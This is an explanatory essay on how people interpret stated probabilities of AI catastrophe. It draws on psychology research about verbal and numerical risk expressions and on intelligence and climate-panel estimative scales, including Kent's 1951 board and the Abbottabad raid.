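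When asked to choose the most likely cause of catastrophe from a list of four, the models picked loss of control over AI 88% of the time and malicious use almost never. Scribner describes experts as generally worried about both. The models could name only one cause, so malicious use may have been a close second, but a user who asked a similar question would not find that out.

Kauk's figures may not match what people see in everyday use. He required a number, used a single English prompt and gave the models no web access. A chatbot that can search may quote several estimates with their sources or decline to choose one, but it may also find the story with the phrase "by 2030".

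## How do listeners understand a stated probability?

A listener can hear a p(doom) figure exactly as the speaker worded it and still misunderstand it. During the controversy of September 2026, Axios suggested that people inside an AI lab can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while people outside hear it as a safety alarm. It asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-10 chance of ending in catastrophe. Axios gave no data on how either group interprets the number. Psychologists have tested how people interpret probabilities, but mostly with forecasts about medicine, money and the climate.

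### Fifty-fifty

In the 1990s, several surveys asked people to estimate the chance of fairly unlikely events, such as dying of breast cancer, and suspiciously many answered 50%. *Fifty-fifty=50%?* (Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin, 1999) reports two studies in which this "blip" at 50% vanished when people chose from a scale that showed the possible answers. The researchers concluded that some people who write "50" in an empty box mean "fifty-fifty" in the everyday sense of having no idea.

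If a minority of respondents write 50% because they have no idea, their answers can badly distort the average. When 80 out of 100 people put a risk at 2% and the other 20 write 50%, the mean is almost 12%.

Listeners also default to 50% when they interpret someone else's forecast. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, gave 1,202 people probabilities in words, in numbers or in both. Those who saw numbers, with or without words, were better at telling low probabilities from high ones and less likely to default to 50%.

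Someone who hears an expert give a p(doom) of 50% can't tell whether it is a considered judgement or means that the expert doesn't know. Interviewers could help by asking a second question, as Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) did in *Measuring risk perceptions*. They asked 1,020 people for their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, and also whether each answer was a good estimate or they did not know the chances. If Axios is right about the labs, an answer of 10% needs this follow-up as much as 50% does.

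### "A small chance" and "unlikely"

Two phrases can express the same probability but draw attention to opposite outcomes. The psychologist Karl Halvor Teigen calls this directionality. He and Wibecke Brun test for it by asking people to finish a sentence. People complete "It is possible that oil prices will go up, because" with reasons for a rise, and "It is not quite certain that oil prices will go up, because" with reasons against one.

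Whether a phrase emphasizes that something could happen or that it might not can change what people do. *The Directionality of Verbal Probability Expressions* (Teigen and Brun, 1999) reports an experiment in which people were willing to try a treatment described as having "some possibility" of helping, but not one whose benefit was described as "somewhat uncertain".

The wording of a forecast also affects who gets credit afterwards. In *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025*, a lecture on his career, Teigen (2025) describes two imaginary forecasters. The first said it was "possible" that oil would reach $20, and the second said it was "not quite certain". Two thirds of one group thought the second forecaster had the higher probability in mind. But when another group learned that oil had reached $20, two thirds said the first forecaster had been more right.

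The best recent evidence comes from *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, in which Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues report eight experiments with 4,150 people. In one, 481 British residents read forecasts that used either "unlikely" or "there is a small possibility". They took both phrases to mean roughly 20%. But when they had to choose a reason for the forecast, 97% of those who read "unlikely" chose a reason why the event would not happen, compared with 20% of those who read "a small possibility".

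In another of the experiments, 802 people each received one of four statements about global warming reaching 3°C, all attributed to the United Nations' climate science panel. The table shows how many climate scientists out of 100 the participants thought would agree with the statement, and how many participants said it made them think of the warming happening.

| Statement | Scientists thought to agree | Thought of it happening |
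|---|---|---|
| It is unlikely to reach 3°C | 42 | 34% |
| There is a small probability it will | 59 | 75% |
| There is a 10–33% probability it will | 62 | 79% |
| It is likely that it will not | 40 | 39% |

The numerical version had much the same effect as "a small probability". If the same holds for AI, people will think about extinction when a researcher says "10% chance of extinction" and about survival when the researcher says "90% chance that we survive", although both statements express the same credence.

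The effect on worry is less clear. All four groups in this experiment were about equally concerned about the climate, but in a later experiment with 873 people, "a small probability" caused more concern than "unlikely". Juanchich and two colleagues had earlier found that players of a computer game were less likely to evacuate when a landslide was described as "unlikely" than when it was described as having "a small probability".

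Listeners can have good reason to respond to the direction of a phrase. Speakers tend to call a 30% chance "unlikely" if someone has just said 50%, and "a chance" if someone has just said 10%. A listener who hears that AI catastrophe is "unlikely" can reasonably guess that the speaker thinks other people are too worried. *The rational side of decision "bias" based on verbal probabilities* describes computer simulations in which decision-makers who took account of direction made more rational choices than those who ignored it.

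Listeners learn even less about likelihood from "could". Teigen found that people who explain why something is risky rarely mention how likely the harm is. They say, for example, that a climber "can fall and be killed". People who were shown test results for a computer battery and asked how long it "can" last tended to pick an extreme value that few batteries reached. Without the number that followed, readers of Evan Hubinger's "could kill all humans" would have learned how bad the outcome might be, but not how likely he thought it was.

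### Percentages, odds and very small numbers

Axios turned 10% into "one-in-10" for its comparison with a plane, which may have made the risk sound worse. In 2000 Paul Slovic and two colleagues asked experienced psychiatrists and psychologists whether to discharge a patient from a mental hospital. Some read that patients like him had a 20% chance of committing a violent act, and 21% of this group refused to discharge him. Others read that 20 out of every 100 such patients would commit a violent act, and 41% refused. The researchers thought that describing the risk as a number of patients made the clinicians picture actual attacks.

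The same could happen when someone hears "1 in 100" instead of "1%" as the probability of human extinction, although a hundred worlds are harder to picture than a hundred patients. Nobody appears to have tested whether the effect still occurs when the cases are this hard to picture.

Equal odds can sound different depending on the numbers used to state them. Some studies found that "1 in 12" sounds more likely than "10 in 120". In 2014, Miroslav Sirota, Marie Juanchich and colleagues published five repeats of the comparison, three of which found no statistically significant difference. When they pooled their results with those of the earlier studies, covering 1,131 people in all, they still found an effect, but it was smaller than first reported. The typical person who saw "1 in 12" rated the risk higher than about two thirds of those who saw "10 in 120".

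Listeners may barely distinguish between very small probabilities. Howard Kunreuther, Nathan Novemsky and Daniel Kahneman (2001) told separate groups that the yearly risk of death from a chemical plant was 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million. The groups rated the plant about equally dangerous, despite the hundredfold range. Their ratings reflected the difference only when the researchers gave them detailed comparisons with other risks, such as car accidents.

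David Thorstad estimates the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.00002%, or 1 in 5 million. A listener who hears only that number would probably react much as she would to 1 in 50,000. If she hears both, she can see that the second is a hundred times larger, but she may still not know whether either is worth worrying about.

### When the outcome is terrible

People may take "a small chance" to mean a different number for a disaster than for drizzle. Researchers used to attribute such differences to how common the event was, with the phrase suggesting a higher number for common events than for rare ones. Weber and Hilton (1990), in *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words*, found that severity also matters, and that neither factor explained some large differences.

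Severe events tend to be rare, so the effects of severity and rarity on how listeners interpret a probability often oppose each other. A study that does not separate them can find an effect in either direction. Adam Harris and Adam Corner (2011) compared events that differed in severity but not in how common they were. People attached higher numbers to the same probability words when the event was worse.

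Politeness may partly explain how listeners interpret a stated probability. Jean-François Bonnefon and Gaëlle Villejoubert (2006) asked people to imagine a patient whose doctor says he will "possibly" develop a condition. Participants took "possibly" to mean a higher probability when the condition was deafness than when it was insomnia, and many thought the doctor was softening bad news.

The extreme severity of human extinction should raise the probability people infer from "a small chance of extinction", and the fact that it has never happened should lower it. The experiments do not show which effect would be stronger.

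Well-informed people can also mistake concern for a high probability. In October 2005, researchers asked public health experts and technology experts how likely bird flu was to start spreading efficiently between humans within three years. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff reports in *Communicating Uncertainty* (Issues in Science and Technology) that most of the health experts gave figures of around 10%, while the technology experts gave much higher ones. He thinks the technology experts had probably noticed how worried the health experts were and assumed that the probability must be high. But a 10% chance of a deadly pandemic is enough to worry about. Anyone who judges an AI researcher's p(doom) by how frightened she sounds could make the same mistake.

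### Does a number make the speaker more believable?

A precise number can make a forecaster look knowledgeable, but her credibility afterwards depends on what happens. Some earlier research found that forecasters who used numbers kept more credibility than those who used words. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) reports two experiments that found the same advantage when a forecaster had given a low probability to an event that then happened. When the event did not happen, forecasters who used words kept more credibility. For high probabilities, the advantage of numbers disappeared. This may be because listeners hear "unlikely" as advice not to expect the event, which looks bad if the event happens and good if it does not. If humanity is still here in 2036, someone who called extinction "unlikely" may get more credit than someone who said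 10%, even if both had the same probability in mind.

Saying that something is certain can also make listeners trust it less. Teigen reports that people trusted the statement "Jack has two cars" more than the statement that it was certain he had two cars. Mentioning certainty may suggest that somebody doubted the claim.

Giving a range is honest, but it can make a speaker seem less sure. In *Climate scientists’ wide prediction intervals may be more likely*, Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues (2019) found that people considered wide ranges less certain than narrow ones, although a wide range is more likely to contain the right answer. An expert who puts p(doom) at 1 to 40% may therefore sound less sure of her forecast than one who says 8 to 12%, even though she has only been more careful.

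Speakers can express uncertainty without losing much trust. In 2020 Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues reported five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Adding a numerical range to a statistic, such as the number of unemployed people, reduced trust only slightly, while saying in words that the figure was uncertain reduced it more. But these were estimates of facts that officials can measure, so a wide range for p(doom) may reduce the public's trust more.

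Disagreement between experts seems to reduce trust more than a stated range or margin of error does. Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice (2020) reviewed experiments on scientific uncertainty and found that conflict among scientists usually lowered trust or belief, while ranges and margins of error often had no effect or a positive one. Experts' P(doom) figures are an extreme case of such conflict.

When two experts agree, listeners may become more confident than either of them. *Combining verbal forecasts* (2022) found that some people who heard two advisers call an event "rather likely" concluded that it was "quite likely". The effect was weaker with numerical forecasts. AI experts share many of their arguments, so the extra confidence listeners take from their agreement would often be misplaced.

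Listeners also consider whom the speaker works for. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026) found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Someone who distrusts Anthropic might dismiss its employees' warnings as marketing, or take them more seriously because they could hurt the company. Axios reported that many people read Hubinger's post as either fear marketing or a terrible blunder.

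### Showing people an AI estimate

Very few experiments have shown people an actual estimate of AI risk and measured how they responded. The clearest example is AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, a small poll that its organisers call "scrappy". About 500 Americans estimated the chance that very advanced AI, if humanity develops it, would lead to extinction or substantial disempowerment, then read one of eleven arguments and estimated it again.

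Overall, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The argument from expert opinion, which included experts' estimates of the probability of human extinction, such as 5%, was the least effective at raising estimates. The median estimate before people saw any argument was 11%, and readers of the poll suggested that the argument did poorly because most people were hearing that experts were less worried than they were.

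This explanation is plausible but uncertain, since only about 45 people would have seen each argument. If it is right, a headline figure of 5% could alarm someone whose own estimate is 1% and reassure someone whose estimate is 15%. In Rethink Priorities' *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation*, the American public's median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI this century was 15%, although the most common answer was around 1%.

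The poll also included a control argument, which claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People found it more compelling than most of the real arguments, but it was among the least effective at raising estimates. In an earlier round, the organisers listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them.

Other researchers have tested warnings instead of probabilities, so their results don't show how listeners interpret a figure such as "10%". *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. People who read dramatic warnings about AI remained just as concerned about its present harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential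 risk was the least effective theme for mobilising them, well behind jobs and children.

### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a Harvard book event at which Nate Soares argued that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. He spoke for 13 minutes, discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for about 35 minutes, then answered questions from the audience. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares report how attendees, surveyed before and after the event, estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The researchers could match both answers for 89 people.

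The median rose from 50% to 70%, which exaggerates how much people changed their minds. Attendees chose from seven ranges, and the median moved from the middle of the 40–60% range to the middle of the next range up. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 kept the same answer, 29 chose a higher range and 6 chose a lower one.

People who knew less about the subject changed their estimates more. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about it, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered them. Among the ten self-described experts, nobody raised their estimate and two lowered theirs, but two people are too few to show a trend. The audience's average confidence also rose, from 2.7 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. The range that contained the first median was labelled "roughly a coin flip", so some people may have chosen it because they had no idea.

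The attendees had chosen to come to an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate in the first survey was ten times the 5% that AI researchers in Katja Grace's survey gave to a similar question, though that question did not assume unimpeded development. The results therefore cannot show what people at Harvard or the public think about AI risk, or how a sceptical audience would respond to the same talk. Half the attendees are also missing from the matched results. If people who found Soares unconvincing were less likely to fill in the second survey, the figures overstate his effect.

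The survey had no control group, so it cannot show that his arguments caused the change. Chance is unlikely to explain it, since 29 people raised their estimates and only 6 lowered them. But attendees may have felt pressure to agree with a speaker they had just applauded, even though their answers were anonymous, or discussion with other people may have mattered more than the arguments. Kestin and Soares could have learned more by randomly assigning people to this talk or to one on another subject. They also asked for the second estimate straight after the event, so nobody knows how many attendees still held it a week later.

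## What have intelligence agencies learned about expressing uncertainty?

Intelligence agencies have spent more than seventy years trying to tell officials how likely dangerous events are. One of their best-known failures came in March 1951, when American officials feared that the Soviet Union and its allies would attack Yugoslavia, a communist country that had broken with Moscow. The official US estimate concluded that an attack that year "should be considered a serious possibility".

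Sherman Kent sat on the Board of National Estimates, which had overseen the estimate that called an attack a "serious possibility". In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), he recalled that a few days after the estimate appeared, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds the board had in mind. Kent said his own were about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the official, who had read "serious possibility" as something much lower.

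Kent then put the same question to the other members of the board. The lowest answer was about 20 to 80 and the highest 80 to 20, with the rest scattered between them. Every member had approved the same sentence, and nobody had noticed that some of them thought an attack unlikely and others thought it very likely. Kent found this more disturbing than the misunderstanding with the State Department. The estimate was the board's twenty-ninth, and he wondered whether its members had only seemed to agree on the previous twenty-eight. (The attack never came.)

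### Kent's scale and the "poets"

Kent and a colleague, the lawyer Max Foster, decided to give the words fixed meanings. They first listed eleven phrases and attached odds to each, but gave up on that list because the evidence could not support such fine distinctions and readers would not have noticed them. They then started from the numbers instead and used only five levels.

| Term | Probability | Give or take about |
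|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points |

The scale has small flaws. For example, a 15% chance falls between the bottom two levels. Kent also counted "unlikely" as a synonym for "probably not", which is 30% in his chart, but he told readers it meant a chance of about one in four.

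The CIA's Sherman Kent reserved the word "possible" for important events that were neither certain nor impossible and whose odds nobody could judge. His first rule was that writers must never attach a modifier to the word. Phrases such as "serious possibility" and "distinctly possible" hint at odds without stating any, so the writer can't be held to them.

Some colleagues laughed at the chart and others ignored it, but the group that slowed Kent down was the one he called the "poets", as opposed to "mathematicians" like himself. They thought that a writer speculating about human affairs could convey only a general impression. One accused him of using artificial definitions to give language a bogus precision. The poets liked phrases such as "may well" because they could suggest that something was more than barely possible even when the evidence didn't support "probably". Kent called this fudging,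 and the poets invited him to try writing without it.

Kent conceded one of the poets' arguments, that many readers were poets too and would miss a carefully chosen meaning however hard the writer had worked on it. A fixed vocabulary was also difficult to enforce. Writers kept using synonyms, and no junior analyst would tell the director of the CIA that a phrase he had just written was against the rules. Kent abandoned the idea of printing the chart in the back of every estimate.

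His colleague David Wark surveyed how people in the field understood such phrases. *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports general agreement on "probable" and a few equivalents, but much disagreement about the rest.

A phrase that Kent would have struck out contributed to President Kennedy's decision to back the Bay of Pigs invasion. In 1961 Kennedy asked his military chiefs to assess the plan, in which Cuban exiles would invade Cuba and overthrow Fidel Castro. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) recounts that the chiefs privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but wrote that the plan had "a fair chance". The report's author, Brigadier General David Gray, thought people would understand this as "not too good". Kennedy took it to mean that the odds were favourable and approved the invasion, which failed within days.

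In January 1976 the US Defense Intelligence Agency began an experiment in putting percentages on judgements in two of its main series of reports, partly because, according to a CIA history, the White House was dissatisfied with the intelligence it was getting. Under today's official scales, however, analysts are still instructed to use words, and the numbers only define what those words mean.

### Today's scales

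The present American rules grew out of two larger failures: the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken 2002 estimate that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Congress responded in 2004 with a law requiring reviewers to check whether intelligence reports properly express uncertainty. According to a paper from the National Intelligence University, the Iraq estimate had given levels of confidence without defining them. Intelligence Community Directive 203 put the requirement into practice in 2007.

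The Office of the Director of National Intelligence set out the current US scale in *Analytic Standards* (2015) and has since amended the document without changing the scale. The British equivalent is the Probability Yardstick, and its latest published version is in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). Both scales have seven bands.

| US terms | US range | UK term | UK range |
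|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | About 40% to below 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | About 55–75% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
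| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% to below 100% |

American analysts can use either of two sets of terms, one built on "likely" and the other on "probable". If they mix the two, they must add a note saying that the paired terms mean the same thing. Otherwise, if an analyst calls one event "likely" and another "probable", a reader might think their chances differ.

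The British bands have gaps between them to avoid "a false impression of accuracy", according to UK Defence Intelligence (2023), which developed the original yardstick in the early 2000s. A sharp boundary at 20% between "highly unlikely" and "unlikely" would suggest that analysts can tell 19% from 21%. But the gaps leave about 30 of the 100 percentage points without a term. An analyst who thinks the chance is 7% must choose between "remote" and "highly unlikely", and one who thinks it is exactly 50% has no term for it. Because the limits are approximate, both can adjust their estimates by a few points without breaking any rule.

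"Realistic possibility" is the sort of phrase that Kent wanted to ban. Readers are much less likely to misread it if they have the published scale that defines it, but someone who sees it in a news report might guess anything from 20% to 80%, as Kent's board did with "serious possibility".

A scale can also mislead readers who are used to a different one. US intelligence analysts would call a 42% chance of a coup "unlikely", while British analysts would call it a "realistic possibility". The next table compares the meanings of two common words on five scales, including the one NATO published in 2016.

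| Scale | "Unlikely" | "Likely" |
|---|---|---|
| Kent, 1964 | 20–40% | 63–87% |
| US directive | 20–45% | 55–80% |
| UK yardstick | About 25–35% | About 55–75% |
| NATO, 2016 | 10–40% | 60–90% |
| Climate panel, 2010 | 0–33% | 66–100% |

None of the three probability scales currently used in intelligence distinguishes between small risks. On the British scale, a 1 in 25 chance and a 1 in a million chance are both "remote", and NATO calls anything below 10% "highly unlikely". The American scale starts at 1%, so it has no term for a risk of 1 in 1,000. This makes little difference to most questions intelligence agencies answer, such as whether a government will fall this year, but it matters a great deal for rare disasters.

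### Likelihood and confidence

Both countries also ask analysts to state their analytic confidence, which is how good the basis for a judgement is, separately from likelihood. An analyst might give a 50% chance both to a rumoured missile test and to heads on a fair coin, but have low confidence in the missile estimate because it rests on one unreliable informant and a good photograph could change her mind.

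The American directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. This sentence breaks the rule:

*We have high confidence that an attack this year is unlikely.*

A hurried reader may remember "high confidence" and "attack" and lose the word that matters. A correct version uses two sentences:

*An attack this year is unlikely. We have high confidence in this judgement because satellite images and two independent sources show the troops going home.*

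The second version also gives the reason for the confidence, as the directive requires. Under the directive, analysts should name the causes of their uncertainty, explain how far a judgement depends on assumptions and, where appropriate, list the signs that would change that judgement.

British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low based on the information they have, how rigorously they have examined it, and how complex and volatile the situation is. Because complexity and volatility count, an analyst with excellent sources may still have only moderate confidence in a forecast about a fast-moving crisis. In a supporting statement, analysts explain where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where possible, what would reduce it.

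In practice, analysts often confuse likelihood with confidence, or give only one of them. Friedman and colleagues describe the January 2017 US assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election, which included the official list of likelihood terms but used none of them in its key judgements. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that President Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, while the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, had "moderate confidence".

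Readers can't tell from those two ratings what the agencies disagreed about. All of them might have thought the claim was 95% likely, with the National Security Agency less satisfied with the sources. Or that agency might have thought the claim was less likely than the others did, say 75%. Analysts have to state both likelihood and confidence for the distinction to help readers.

### The climate panel's scale

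The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses a similar system for a different purpose. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the IPCC's scales, which remain in use. The IPCC's *Background material* (2026), prepared for a workshop that February, cites the note to explain how authors state their confidence.

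| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The panel's bands are nested, unlike those of the intelligence scales. Anything "exceptionally unlikely" is also "very unlikely" and "unlikely", so an author who writes "unlikely" rules out high probabilities but not one in a thousand. An American analyst who uses the same word also rules out very low probabilities.

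The panel has five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. Authors choose a level based on how strong the evidence is and how well it agrees, and they have to describe both in the text so that readers can trace the judgement. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, they say so and give neither a likelihood nor a confidence level. When they give the likelihood of an event, their confidence should normally be high or very high, so a reader who sees "very likely" with no mention of confidence can assume that the evidence is good.

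Intelligence analysts can rarely decline to give an estimate. Kent complained that an official who heard "it is impossible to estimate" would ask what the analysts were paid for, or threaten to get the answer from people who knew less. His successors need confidence ratings largely because they have to give likelihoods even when the evidence is poor.

Some of the panel's other rules address problems psychologists have found in how people state and hear probabilities. Authors must not use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. They should consider giving both sides of a risk, such as the chance of dying and the chance of surviving, because people react differently to the two. Mastrandrea and colleagues also suggest that each member of a team write down an estimate before the group discusses it, since groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it. If Kent's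 board had done this in 1951, its members would have discovered their disagreement before they published.

Janzwood's *Confident, likely, or both?* cites criticism that, despite the guidance, the panel's authors applied the scales inconsistently in the Fifth Assessment Report and that the differences between the scales remain unclear.

### Do readers understand the scales?

An official scale is useful only if readers interpret its words as defined. In 2009 the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues showed people sentences from the climate panel's reports and asked what probabilities the authors had in mind. One group saw only the words. A second could consult the panel's table of definitions. A third saw the numbers inside the sentence, as in "very likely (90% chance or greater)".

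The third group's answers matched the official meanings best, and its members gave narrower ranges than the others. People who had access to the table did worse, although it contained the same numbers. Later studies repeated the experiment, including one with people from 24 countries in 17 languages, and again found that numbers inside the sentence worked better. Bonnie Wintle and colleagues found the same for the American intelligence scale in 2019.

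Unlike these studies, Mandel and Irwin's experiment tested numbers without words. Participants saw the NATO scale, then a fictional intelligence report about 1,000 displaced civilians. The report said that half of them were "likely" or "unlikely" to survive (or to die), gave NATO's numerical range instead of the word, or gave both. Participants then gave their best estimate of the probability that the analyst meant.

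| Format | Best estimate within NATO's range | Answered 49–51% |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 40% | 37% |
| Words and numbers | 69% | 9% |
| Numbers | 69% | 6% |

People who saw only words gave almost the same median answer for "likely" and "unlikely", at or very near 50%. Some of those who answered 50% gave 50% as the lowest and the highest probability the analyst could have meant. Mandel and Irwin suspect that about one person in ten could not translate the words into numbers.

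The comparison slightly favors numbers, because a participant who has just read "a 60%–90% chance" only has to pick a number between 60 and 90, whereas one who has read "likely" has to remember a table. But officials who read intelligence reports have to remember the table too. It may be more surprising that 31% of the people who saw numbers gave a best estimate outside the range in front of them. The participants were members of the public in the United States and Canada, recruited online, and officials who read such reports every day might do better.

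Publishing definitions separately did little good. Among people who saw only words in the sentence, some got NATO's table with the numbers and others got just the ordered list of terms, and both groups' best estimates were equally poor. People who chose to look at the table again before answering did better, but still not as well as people who had numbers in the sentence. An agency that prints its scale inside the back cover, as Kent's supporters wanted, should expect most readers to guess what the terms mean.

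It is less clear whether words add anything to the numbers. Mandel and Irwin found no benefit from including both. They also cite a 2016 study by Peter Knapp and colleagues on the side effects of a cancer treatment. People who read that a side effect was "common" and affected "up to 1 in 10" patients overestimated the risk much more than people who read only "up to 1 in 10". Words may do more harm when they have strong everyday meanings, as "common" does.

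Report writers tend to prefer to express uncertainty in words, while their readers tend to prefer numbers. An agency that asks its analysts which format works best may therefore get a different answer than its readers would give.

### What rounding costs

The case for using a few broad bands of probability depends on analysts being unable to make meaningful finer distinctions. Friedman and colleagues tested this on 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, the tournament that produced the first superforecasters. The forecasts came from 1,832 people who gave numerical probabilities between 2011 and 2015 for 380 questions about world politics, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date.

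The researchers compared the original numbers with coarser versions that matched the ways analysts commonly express uncertainty. Phrases such as "we assess" or "we judge" show only that the writer thinks something is more likely than not, so they divide probabilities into two bins. Confidence levels used in place of likelihoods make three bins, the official scales make seven, and whole percentages from 0 to 100 make 101.

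Suppose one analyst thinks a coup has a 22% chance and another thinks 43%. On the American scale both write "unlikely", and a reader who assumes the middle of the band reads both as 32.5%. If the analysts are well calibrated, this rounding adds about 0.011 to the expected Brier score (the squared-error penalty) for each forecast. A scale with only two bins can add much more. If an analyst who is 95% sure writes "we assess" and a reader takes this as 75%, the expected score rises by 0.04.

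Rounding can improve accuracy, however, when an analyst is overconfident. If she says 99% for events that happen 90% of the time, rounding her forecasts to 97%, the middle of the top band, brings them closer to the actual frequency. Friedman and colleagues took this possibility seriously because experts on foreign policy are often overconfident.

In the tournament, rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, even when the researchers rounded only to the seven official bands. The result held for different scoring rules and kinds of question, and it did not depend on extreme probabilities or short deadlines. The ability to make fine distinctions was not confined to people who were highly educated or good with numbers.

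Barbara Mellers, one of the researchers, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, which runs a project to predict mass killings, that rounding discards information from "the most accurate and thoughtful forecasters". Friedman added that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events. This makes sense because, with a single band from 1% to 5%, a 1% risk and a 5% risk are reported as the same.

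The study covers questions that resolved soon enough to be scored, so it does not show that anyone can tell a 3% chance from a 5% chance on a question about the year 2100. It does refute the general claim that subjective judgements about politics contain no more detail than seven words can convey. There is also some evidence from professional analysts. David Mandel and Alan Barnes found in 2014 that forecasts in Canadian intelligence reports were surprisingly well calibrated.

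### Abbottabad

In the spring of 2011, President Obama had to decide whether to send troops to a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The CIA believed a tall man walking in its courtyard might be Osama bin Laden, but nobody had a clear picture of his face. This time the president's advisers gave him numerical estimates of the probability that the man was bin Laden, ranging from 30 or 40% to 95%.

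The advisers mostly worked from the same evidence. Michael Morell, the CIA's deputy director, put the probability that bin Laden was in the compound at about 60%. He told Obama that the circumstantial case for Iraqi weapons of mass destruction had been stronger. Officials who remembered the Iraq intelligence failure tended to give lower figures than those who had spent years hunting bin Laden.

Obama cut the discussion short by saying that the chance was fifty-fifty, "a flip of the coin". He later told the journalist Mark Bowden that the probabilities had disguised uncertainty instead of giving him useful information. He approved the raid, and bin Laden was there.

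Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser's *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (2015) examines the episode and argues that the numbers were not the problem, because a decision-maker can always combine a range of estimates into a single probability by giving each the weight it deserves. If four advisers say 40%, 60%, 80% and 95%, and the president has no reason to trust one more than another, he should act on their average, about 69%. The range shows that his advisers disagree, but it does not change the odds he should act on.

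By this reasoning, 50% was too low. Whether this mattered depends on how bad a failed raid would have been. If a raid was worth ordering at any probability above 35%, Obama should have gone ahead at either 50% or 69%. If he needed at least 60%, an estimate of 50% would have led him to call it off. Since he approved the raid while calling the odds even, he must have thought even odds were good enough, or privately believed the odds were better.

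Friedman and Zeckhauser also think a statement of confidence is most useful when it describes how far new information could move the estimate. If another month of surveillance would probably leave a 60% estimate where it was, waiting would gain little and would give the secret time to leak. If the month would instead raise the estimate to 90% or cut it to 10%, waiting might be well worth the risk. Obama could not have told which situation he was in from a report that gave only "moderate confidence".

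Their analysis may be a little hard on Obama. He could reasonably have suspected that all his advisers were overconfident, as the CIA had been about Iraq, and moved their average towards 50% to allow for it. But he did not explain his estimate that way, and "a flip of the coin" sounds more like the "fifty-fifty" people say when they have no idea.

In 1951, Kent's board approved the phrase "serious possibility" without discovering that its members' estimates ran from 20% to 80%. Obama's advisers disagreed about as widely in 2011, but because they gave him numbers, he knew they disagreed and could ask each of them why.

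### Objections to numbers

Agencies that avoid numbers usually say that numbers suggest false precision. The UK government says it uses words so that readers do not take judgements as more exact than they are, because most judgements are not based on quantitative data. The US National Intelligence Council said in 2007 that precise numbers "would imply more rigor than we intend".

An analyst who writes "63%" may claim more precision than the evidence supports, but "between 50 and 75%" is as vague as a word and much harder to misread. Choosing a word also requires a numerical judgement, because an analyst who writes "likely" under the British yardstick has already decided that the probability is about 55 to 75%. Friedman and colleagues' results also suggest that agencies should worry about discarding real precision as well as inventing it.

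In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former American analyst argues that even seven bands are too many. The writer recalls debates over whether an event was likely or very likely, and proposes four categories, partly because they would make forecasts more accurate. The writer offers no data for that claim, which conflicts with the tournament evidence. The writer also says analysts work in steps of five percentage points, but four of the seven American bands are at least 15 points wide.

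The writer's experience of how analysts work is harder to dismiss. Only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments the writer had written or edited used the official framework. The writer adds that some of the best intelligence work happens in quick emails and telephone calls, where nobody looks up a chart. A four-step scale that analysts used might inform readers better than a seven-step scale they ignored. The UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* address this problem by allowing other phrases, provided the analyst explains what they mean.

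Another objection is that numbers expose analysts to blame. If an analyst gives an attack a 10% chance and it happens, a critic can quote the figure against her. Kent thought analysts chose vague phrases to avoid such blame, looking for an expression that "absolves us completely of the responsibility". The current American directive tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements in order to reduce the risk of being wrong.

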